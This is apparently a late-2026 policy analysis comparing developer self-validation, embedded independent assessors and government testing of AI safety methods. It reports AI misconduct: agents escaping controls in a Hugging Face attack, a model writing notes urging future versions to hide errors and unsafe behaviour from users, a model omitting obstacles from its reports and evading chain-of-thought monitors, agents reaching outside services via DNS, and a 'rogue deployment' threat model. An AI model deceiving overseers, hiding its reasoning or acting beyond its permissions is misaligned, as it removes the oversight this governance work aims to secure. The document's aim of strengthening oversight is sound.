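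Voluntary disclosure also puts the companies that disclose at a disadvantage. California built its complaint partly on OpenAI's own reports, so the state would have had less evidence against a competitor that published nothing. Requiring every frontier developer to report would remove much of that disadvantage, and OpenAI now supports such a requirement. Lehane wants a law requiring companies to promptly notify anyone whose protected systems or confidential information their models have materially accessed, altered or destroyed by getting around security controls. He also writes that AI-accelerated development "demands more than voluntary commitments", and he asks for mandatory testing and independent assessment. So OpenAI no longer thinks validation should be left to developers, though it still accepts most of the premises behind that view.

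## The case for independent assessors

The second main position on validating safety methods is that organisations independent of the developer should test them. Advocates want these assessors to work inside the company, where the logs and unreleased models are, with money the company doesn't control. OpenAI now wants the law to require independent assessment. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give outside assessors access, but it is still undecided who should pay them in the long run.

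### What outside testers have found

The clearest evidence for using independent assessors comes from a test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, two nonprofits, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and Redwood Research, each sent a researcher into OpenAI to look for weaknesses in the system. They found an exploit that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They also found a possible way for Codex agents to get around security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) adds that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began.

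OpenAI was already expanding the system and might have closed some of these gaps without help. Still, two visitors found them in only three weeks. OpenAI says it has since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified the patches.

Most earlier outside testing covered models instead. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes assessments the company arranged for GPT-5, which covered long autonomous work, scheming, deception, planning of laboratory work and hacking. Such tests can give useful warnings. In the first half of 2026, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running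 without human knowledge. In the attack on Hugging Face that July, OpenAI's agents acted outside their controls without the company noticing, although this wasn't quite what METR had described.

### The agreements of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Amodei pledged to embed independent evaluators at Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly followed. Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, to test its safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly because it considers the work urgent, but says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. It is also talking to METR and other nonprofits that plan to try out parts of the arrangement at their own expense, CNBC reports.

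The White House accord of 29 September extended the idea to most of the largest American developers but, as CNBC noted, left open who would fund the assessors, how much they would see and to whom they would report. OpenAI had published its own preferences a week earlier. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these included time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them.

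On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Access | Model or safety method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems | Both |
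| METR, first assessment | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Mainly the model |
| METR, second assessment | OpenAI's monitoring | Not yet agreed | Safety method |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts | OpenAI's tests |
| Goodfire | Models' internal computations during training | Internal models and systems | Mainly the model |

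Apollo will send six people to OpenAI for four months to examine four claims. Two are that strong tests don't provoke the models to subvert their developers' intentions and that the models haven't tried to do so during internal use. Another is that training gave them no incentive for subversion. Examining the remaining claim, that subversive reasoning would be detectable, comes closest to testing a safety method, because many monitors rely on reading that reasoning. One recent reason to check is that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

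Transluce will evaluate OpenAI's tests. The Frontier Model Forum calls such work confirmatory, because the assessor examines how the developer reached its conclusions and whether the evidence supports them. This could be very useful, since a reviewer looking for gaps in coverage might have noticed the missing sycophancy test before OpenAI released its GPT-4o update.

Goodfire will use its own interpretability tools to monitor training runs and help OpenAI debug them. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some findings. Goodfire is therefore closer to supplying a safety method than to assessing one, and thezvi compares the arrangement to contract work.

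Only METR's second assessment is wholly about a safety method, and the two sides haven't agreed on its scope. OpenAI says these first assessments focus on training and internal use. None is set up to measure how often a filter wrongly blocks customers or what it costs to run on their traffic, so the public will still depend on developers' own figures for both.

### What assessors may see and publish

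Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks from early December, and both organizations intend to follow it with about eight weeks of work in early 2027. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can ask for the removal of non-public information.

The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a large gap, because unreleased models were behind the Hugging Face attack. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full version, so somebody with authority over the company should see those results.

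Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can request redactions to protect confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. These terms are better than the summer's, when METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report, published only a broad summary and couldn't disclose the redactions on their own.

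Altman had promised access like an employee's, and these agreements don't provide it. Transluce says so about its own pilot. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that METR had proposed that assessors ideally get the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

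OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, according to NPR's report, carried by HeadTopics as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. The Straits Times reports that developers also worry that embedded staff could take trade secrets to a rival.

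How much these limits matter depends on the question. Transluce may not need Slack to judge whether a set of alignment tests has gaps. But limited access makes it much harder to find a problem that nobody thought to put in the agreement. Thezvi objects that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, and internal messages would be an obvious place to look for evidence.

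### OpenAI's dismissal of three employees

While OpenAI was negotiating these agreements, it dismissed three safety researchers. According to CNBC, a spokesperson said they had violated company policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to third parties.

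OpenAI disputed Balesni's characterisation. It said it was committed to embedding external assessors and was finalising contracts with them. It signed those contracts a few weeks later.

The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right, and both may be, since an employee could break a rule on confidential information by telling an assessor something important. According to thezvi, all three dismissed employees had worked closely on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, so other employees could reasonably conclude that helping an assessor is risky. That would make assessments less effective even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, because outsiders often depend on staff to tell them where to look. Written rules on what employees may tell an assessor, and protection for those who follow them, would remove much of this doubt without giving assessors access to everything.

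### Small staffs and company goodwill

METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since donors may pay commitments over several years, but the increase is still large. Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds tests for particular industries, also raised $40 million and grew from eight employees to about 30 during the year, CNBC reports.

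Independent assessors' staffs are growing but still small. METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees. Placing a six-person team, the size of Apollo's, at each of five frontier developers would take 30 people, more than half of METR's staff. Assessors also have to work quickly, because a developer may replace a model before a four-month assessment is finished.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows the effect of this shortage. Three outside researchers, two of them from METR, had only six days on site over three visits. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones. More staff would help, but so would more time, which OpenAI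 controlled.

METR took no payment from OpenAI for the investigation. It doesn't accept payment for any of its risk assessments, though companies have given it access and tokens (free use of their models), according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Transluce isn't taking payment for its pilot either, but OpenAI pays the computing costs and provides devices and workspace.

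Refusing a fee removes only one source of pressure. An assessor whose reputation depends on testing the newest models needs to keep access to them. One interviewee in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) says that evaluators have to stay on the companies' "good side", and blames this for short testing periods and limited access. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) lists other conflicts of interest. An assessor may own shares in a developer they used to work for, or hope for a job at one they are testing. A developer could also try to buy an assessor. Thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

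Assessors sometimes withhold approval. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports that in February 2026 Apollo examined an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and declined to provide a formal assessment. But without legal authority, an assessor can't stop a model's release by refusing to endorse it.

### A clearinghouse to pay and assign assessors

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, is the most developed proposal for separating assessors from developers' money. Congress would create a federal clearinghouse to accredit auditing firms against minimum standards. Developers that opt in would pay the clearinghouse a fee, which would fund the accredited auditors. The clearinghouse would also assign auditors to audits, so a developer could not choose its auditor or switch to another after a bad report.

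The federation would have private auditors do the technical work under government oversight. It prefers this to having a federal agency do the testing, because it thinks recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened agencies' independence and expertise.

Who chooses the assessor may matter as much as who pays. Suppose three assessors each have an independent 30% chance of missing a serious flaw. A developer that can hire all three and publish only the most favourable report will get one that misses the flaw with probability $1-0.7^3$, or about 66%. If the clearinghouse assigns a single assessor and requires it to publish, the chance is 30%. Strict rules against bribery wouldn't solve this problem, because no assessor in the example is dishonest.

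Pooling the fees also spreads the financial loss from offending a developer. If a firm has five equal clients and loses one over a critical report, it loses a fifth of its income. If five developers each pay $20 million into a pool and one leaves, the pool also loses a fifth of its money, but all the assessors share the loss. However, participation is voluntary. Developers that expect bad results have the most reason to stay out, and those that join could jointly threaten to leave. A compulsory fee would fix this, but the assessors' independence from the industry that collectively funds them would also depend on who governs the fund.

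Fathom, a policy nonprofit, has proposed a marketplace in which the government licenses independent verification organisations to test whether companies meet safety criteria. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, assessors that need developers' business might "start rubber-stamping stuff". California has passed two laws based on this model. A licence can keep out incompetent assessors, but if developers choose among the licensed ones, they can still favour the most lenient.

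Illinois has gone further by making independent audits mandatory. From 2028, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to commission these audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The audits check whether companies comply with requirements, not whether their safety methods work. Because developers commission their own auditors, the law also leaves in place the conflict of interest that the clearinghouse is meant to remove.

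### Comparing companies without their permission

Some tests don't need a developer's cooperation. METR assessed models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models) without the companies' involvement. An outside tester can also run the same test on every company's public models and compare the results. For example, it might give AI agents 25 scenarios in which they could cheat on a task and find that one model cheats in 1% of runs and three others in 4%, 8% and 50%.

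Developers' reports can't easily provide such a comparison, because each company chooses its own scenarios and definition of cheating. A customer who read only that the third model had cheated in 8% of runs wouldn't know whether that was good or bad. The first model's 1% would show that a much lower rate is achievable, making it harder for the other developers to argue that frequent cheating is unavoidable.

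Large gaps in such a ranking are much better evidence than small ones. If the tester runs all 25 scenarios equally often, each accounts for 4% of the runs. The second model could have reached 4% by always cheating in one scenario and never in the others, and replacing that scenario might give it the same score as the first. The fourth model must have cheated in at least 13 scenarios.

A comparison like this tests models, so it can't show which safety method produced a low rate. The best result could come from the model's safety training, some other feature, or its ability to recognise a test. An assessor inside the company could compare versions trained with and without a method and check their activations for signs that they recognise the test. Public rankings also give developers a reason to train on similar scenarios, which in Anthropic's experiments improved the test score without reducing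 misbehaviour elsewhere. Testers could make this harder by keeping some scenarios secret and replacing them regularly.

Independence doesn't make the tests more accurate. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood, describes how hard it is to ensure that results are informative about a model outside the test's specific settings.

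## The case for public funding and government authority

Supporters of the third main position think public bodies should pay for validating safety methods and run the tests, and some also want them to be able to stop a release. They argue that AI products can harm people who never bought them and had no say in how carefully they were tested. A government can spend tax money on tests that no customer would pay for. It can also force a company to give testers access, which independent assessors cannot do.

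People who accept all of this may still disagree about what the government should do, because funding research, testing models and controlling releases are separate jobs. A government could fund research and leave the testing to others, or test every model without having power over its release.

### What research grants can reach

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research, in July 2025 with just over £15 million. New partners later brought the total to £27 million, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The fund received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and supported 60 projects. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, averaged roughly £450,000, and could include cloud computing and advice from AISI researchers.

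Some of this money is private. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The other funders include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, several philanthropies, and British, Canadian and Australian public bodies.

The three projects the institute singled out are all early research, and none would test a safety method on a product's users. LawZero, a nonprofit, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. A group led by economists at Yale and MIT is studying which rules and incentives would keep AI systems in line, and a Stanford team wants to make training outcomes more predictable.

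Grants of this size could pay for such a trial only with some kinds of test. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million takes three million exchanges. Paying people £20 an hour to judge them, at a minute each, would cost £1 million, the largest grant available. An automatic grader that costs a tenth of a penny per exchange would do it for £3,000, though its mistakes would weaken the result. Trials with skilled people would cost too much. At $1 million per team, the whole fund would pay for about 35 teams trying to misuse a model, and if all of them failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 8%.

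Access to live traffic limits research on filters and chat behaviour more than money does. A researcher with £1 million can test a method on public conversations or on a downloadable model, but needs a developer's permission to try it on live traffic. Several of the Alignment Project's backers have that traffic. If one of them promised to run the two or three best methods in shadow deployment, that might help grant holders more than its money.

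Staged validation also needs continued funding, since a method that does well at one stage is ready for a more expensive one. The UK AI Security Institute had said that applications for the next round would open in the summer. Its *The Alignment Project* now says that applications are closed and a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

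### Safeguarded AI

Another British programme planned for a demonstration from the beginning. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, set up Safeguarded AI to find out whether AI systems can come with numerical safety guarantees. Its programme director, Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, objects that a test without failures gives very little confidence about prompts the testers didn't try. He would prefer a guarantee of the form

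$$P(\text{unsafe outcome}\mid C)\le p\quad\text{for every } C\in I$$

where $C$ is one set of starting conditions and $I$ is an infinite family of plausible ones. A test can only sample from $I$, while a proof could cover all of it.

The plan relies on a "gatekeeper" built from AI models. One component helps experts write a mathematical model of the setting, such as a power grid, and a precise definition of what would be unsafe there. Another searches for a proof that an AI controlling the grid will stay within the limit $p$, and a separate program checks the proof. A third retrains the controlling AI to make such proofs easier to find. The guarantee is only as good as the model of the grid. If the experts leave out storms that bring down two power lines at once, the proof doesn't cover them, so people have to audit the model.

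The programme was meant to end with a demonstration in at least one narrow field where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. Dalrymple also wanted some organisation to keep a safeguarded system running in production. After early feedback, ARIA moved the call for applications from last to second in its sequence of funding calls, so that the needs of future users could shape the tools sooner. It also widened the search beyond strict bounds to include some methods whose guarantees hold only in the limit.

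The change of order makes sense for any safety method, because a team that learns about cost limits and false alarms at the end may have to start over, as Anthropic did with its classifiers. But the method itself suits power grids better than chatbots, because engineers can model most of a grid's behavior, while nobody can do the same for what millions of people will type.

### Government testers in Britain and the United States

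Britain and the United States each have a public body that tests advanced models, but the two are in very different condition. UK AISI has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and has priority access to leading models. In October 2026 the British government promised it another £120 million, plus £100 million for a new laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

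Its American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department, was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until the government recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It has a budget of $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, about an eighth of the British institute's. Even spread over four years, Britain's additional £120 million would add several times the American budget each year.

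The US centre has also had trouble keeping a leader. The government hired and fired one director within days in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of the centre's parent institute now also serves as acting director. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

In autumn the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, citing coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others expect the move to bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

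Publishing test results matters more here than the size of the budget, because customers and rival developers can learn nothing from results that stay inside the government. UK AISI has published awkward findings about the models it tests, including how often their reasoning refers to being tested, so other researchers can challenge its conclusions.

Both bodies are known mainly for testing models, and a government could reasonably ask them to test safety methods too. The Associated Press points to the American road safety agency, which crashes cars with dummies inside, publishes the results and uses them to set national standards. The AI equivalent would be a public test of several companies' filters on the same attacks and harmless questions.

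### Anthropic's proposal for power to block a release

In June 2026 the two largest American AI start-ups each published a plan for a federal law. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes rules for developers that train models with more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The rules concern biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could make those dangers worse.

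Each developer would test its own models and publish a risk report at least every six months. It would also have to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, who would see the unredacted report, get access to the most capable models and publish a review. The government or a common industry fund could pay for the evaluations. To stop companies from choosing lenient evaluators, agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. Anthropic would ideally like a government agency to be able to do this work itself, perhaps eventually replacing the private evaluators.

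The power to block comes last, and Anthropic offers it as a set of options. A government agency could act in four situations:

1. The developer hasn't completed and published the required reports and evaluations.
2. The evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the result.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access.
4. The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards working.

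The agency could then seek fines, forbid the developer to deploy more models until it fixes the problem, or in extreme cases restrict models already in use. Suggested limits on this power include requiring the agency to go to court and preventing it from acting on its own view of the risk.

The third situation would considerably strengthen the position of today's assessors. OpenAI can currently refuse an assessor's request and lose only some credibility. Under this rule, it could also lose the right to deploy its next model.

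The fourth makes validating safety methods legally important, because a dangerous model could stay on the market only if its safeguards were good enough. But the evaluator would base that judgement on a risk report, access to models and reasonable answers to questions. Anthropic doesn't include live traffic in that list, so the evaluator would have to take the developer's word for how a filter performs on it. The evaluator would also be reviewing a report that may appear only twice a year, so a developer could release a model and replace it before any outsider had finished judging it.

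### OpenAI's weaker alternative

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes expanding government testing while leaving release decisions to developers. The US centre would get permanent legal status and more money, and the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation of their capabilities and safeguards before public release. The centre could recommend changes, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If the centre missed its deadline for any reason, the developer could release the model without penalty.

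*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Fatima Faisal Khan, 2026), a close reading of the plan of the same name, concludes that "mandatory" has become closer to "advisory". A developer that ignored a warning would face bad publicity and perhaps lawsuits, but Khan notes that neither undoes a catastrophe. The deadline makes this worse because the rule would constrain developers least when the centre was busiest. If five developers each submitted a model every two months, and each evaluation occupied a team for a month, a centre with two teams could finish only 24 of the 30 evaluations each year. At least six models would be released without one.

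A pre-release test also comes too early to show how attackers adapt to a filter or how often it blocks real customers. OpenAI proposes periodic assessments by certified outsiders, covering internal monitoring and how well safeguards work. These would be a better place to measure attackers' adaptation and the blocking of customers.

The companies also disagree about state laws. OpenAI wants federal law to replace state rules on the same risks. Anthropic would accept that only if the federal law were at least as strong as its own proposal. Khan warns that if Congress moves too fast, it could override laws that already work, such as California's SB 53, years before federal testers have methods to replace them.

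### Voluntary review, then an improvised ban

President Trump chose neither plan. On 2 June 2026 he signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The text in the Federal Register rules out reading this as a licence or permit requirement. The Next Web reports that an earlier draft proposed a mandatory 90-day review and formal authority to evaluate models.

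The order focuses on hacking ability. Officials are to build a classified test, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside could catch a mistake. It recommends bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have the necessary security clearances and don't depend on developers' money.

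Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government imposed the export controls that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Until then, it had mainly applied such controls to chips and other hardware. Its letter to Anthropic gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

To get the controls lifted, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks itself, work with the government on standards and releases for future models, and report malicious activity, according to *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (The Indian Express, 2026). The White House also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI complied but said this should not become the long-term default, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026).

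This episode weakens the argument that the United States can avoid government control by not legislating for it. The government could already stop a model without publishing a test, stating an error rate or defining what would satisfy it. Anthropic had published its framework two days before the ban, and the framework's limits would have ruled out much of what followed, though they might also have prevented a quick response. A jailbreak reported by another company isn't one of the four situations, so the agency would have needed an assessment that found a significant risk. Anthropic does suggest temporary measures for imminent catastrophes, subject to a court's later approval.

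### Bills before Congress

The FRONTIER Act has the broadest scope of the bills. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with colleagues on 23 July. It covers developers that train models with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times Anthropic's threshold. As introduced, it would require independent audits and published risk frameworks. According to Fist, Khan and colleagues in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, developers would also have to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the risks from internal use and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The rules on internal use are valuable because most of 2026's serious incidents involved models in training or testing.

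The original bill would have stopped states from adding their own duties in the same areas. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), on 19 November Trahan released an outline, but not the full text, of a version that would let stronger state laws survive. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. Democrats take control of both houses in January, which helps Trahan's version, though the president could veto it.

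A second bipartisan bill, the American AI Security Act of 10 November, would give the government more control. Developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before release and after substantial changes. The review would last 30 days, extendable by another 30, and developers would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. As in OpenAI's plan, a developer could release the model if the government did not finish its review in time.

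| Plan | Who examines the model | Consequence of a bad result | If the government is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | Independent evaluator, perhaps later a public agency | Fines or a block on deployment, possibly through a court | No release deadline for the government |
| OpenAI's blueprint | US centre | Developer publishes its response and decides | Release allowed |
| Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | No power to refuse release | Access lasts 30 days at most |
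| American AI Security Act | NSA | Release generally waits for the recommended changes | Release allowed |

Leadership Now Project, a group of business executives, has also called for government authority to halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks, Lau and colleagues report.

### Political pressure, skills and speed

Critics of government control can find plenty of support in the events of 2026. Trump dropped the broader version of his executive order, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Pressure can also work against a company. Before the export ban, Anthropic had fallen out with the government by refusing to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons (LBC, *Anthropic disables top-tier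 AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*). No public evidence shows that this dispute led to the ban, but without published criteria, outsiders cannot rule it out.

Published tests, equal treatment of models with similar capabilities and a right of appeal would make such suspicions easier to check. Anthropic proposes versions of all three. They wouldn't protect a testing body from losing its director or its budget, the kind of loss that caused the US centre's troubles. Moving the technical work to research centres with long contracts would help somewhat.

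The shortage of skills looks easier to solve. Khan argues that the main cost of a good public tester is expert staff, because running tests takes far less computing than training a model. A draft House bill implied about $100 million a year for the US centre, ten times its current budget. Britain has shown that a government can hire people from frontier developers. Many of them may later want to return to the industry, so Khan recommends conflict-of-interest rules and cooling-off periods. Khan also thinks government testers might be quicker to set up than a market of private ones, since there are only about five frontier developers to cover.

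Skilled public testers still make dangerous mistakes. Mythos 5 attempted its attack on real people during a UK AISI evaluation, so government laboratories need the same checks on their test environments as companies do. They also depend on companies for knowledge. OpenAI wants the US centre to work with developers on its measurements of self-improving AI. Khan warns that whoever defines such a benchmark defines what counts as dangerous, and wants public bodies to decide the final wording.

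Speed is harder to fix. A developer that releases a new version every six weeks and faces a 30-day review each time would spend most of the year waiting for approval. OpenAI suggests thresholds for deciding which later versions need a new evaluation. This is sensible for small updates, but even a minor change to a model can break a probe, so the thresholds should also account for effects on safeguards.

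If the centre misses a deadline, Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. The developer would lose sales because the government had hired too few testers. This would at least give the industry a reason to lobby for the centre's budget.

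## The case that staged validation is not enough

Developers, independent assessors and governments could all run the same staged tests, and some critics think the tests would miss the worst failures no matter who ran them. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People can validate a safety method only on models that already exist.
2. The most dangerous failures will come from more capable models.
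3. Some of those failures cannot be undone.
4. Success in staged tests therefore gives little assurance where it matters most.

The premises are mostly sound. Some serious failures, such as bad answers to suicidal users, don't require a more capable model, but breaking into Hugging Face required a model that could hack. OpenAI could withdraw its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, but nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them.

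But the conclusion needs two further assumptions, and most of the disagreement is about them. The first is that a method's success on today's model is weak evidence that it will work on the next one. The second is that developers won't get a warning in time to act on it.

Suppose a method that works on one model has a 90% chance of working on its successor. If nobody retests it, the chance that it still works after six generations is $0.9^6$, or 53%. Retesting it on every model would catch most failures, if they appear in tests. The critics worry about a failure that first appears in real use, in a model that can do permanent damage.

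### From one model to its successor

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6.2 Astra with the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The two performed similarly on most alignment evaluations, but the newer model more often left out known obstacles when it reported on its work, and it showed more signs of evaluation awareness. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI also found regressions in jailbreak resistance and changed which high-risk requests the model refuses.

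A developer that had validated such a monitor on GPT-6 Astra would therefore have overestimated how well it works on the successor, at least in those tests. thezvi expects this kind of monitoring to soon have little value where it matters most, but concedes that for now, monitors with access to a model's actions as well as its reasoning can catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

Designs seem to carry over to new models better than measurements do. Anthropic still uses filters based on its 2025 classifiers, though it had to redesign them. But the low false alarm rate it measured on Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave customers little basis for predicting the rate on Fable 5.

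Developers can say in advance where they expect their evidence to apply. Anthropic did so in 2025, when it judged the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to be very low but not negligible. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company argued that this assessment also applied to future models within a specified scope. Stating the scope is useful because others can then see when the evidence no longer applies.

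Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) still cites experience with earlier models as one of four reasons for thinking that the company's newer models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It also lists as a limitation that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February.

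### Low risk because of limited capabilities

An outside review of that rating gives the critics some of their best evidence. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

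The review was fairly lightweight, and the reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR says none of its conclusions changed before publication.

The reason for a low risk matters because limited capabilities don't last. Let $a$ be the chance that a model attempts something catastrophic, $c$ the chance that it would succeed if nothing stood in its way, and $s$ the chance that safeguards stop it. Roughly, the risk is

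$$R=a\,c\,(1-s)$$

If $c$ is 0.1% for a weaker model, the risk can't exceed 0.1%, even if the training and the safeguards are worthless. If $c$ is 50% for a later model, keeping the risk at or below 0.1% requires $a(1-s)$ to be no more than 0.2%. A good record with the weaker model wouldn't show that the developer can achieve this, because the risk from that model would have been low even if the training and the safeguards didn't work.

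METR reached a similar conclusion about AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published the review 113 days after 15 July. A threshold can't give much early warning if people are still arguing months later about whether a model has crossed it.

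### Which failures give early warning

Many failures do turn out to be easy to notice. Rein (2026) observes in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that current AIs are still relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers, and that the recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and written reasoning. He links to an OpenAI case in which an agent used DNS, the internet's address lookup system, to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the run ended after another two and a half hours.

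Evidence of dangerous behavior can go unnoticed while a developer releases new models. Anthropic's first search of its evaluation transcripts found three break-ins but missed another set of transcripts with internet access. The company came across that set in August while assembling material for METR, and it contained a fourth break-in, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. By then Anthropic had released Fable 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed. A first scan of roughly 481 million transcripts passed 9.2 million to Claude for review, which found the same four incidents and no others as severe. That result is reassuring about the past, but it came too late to influence decisions about the models released in between.

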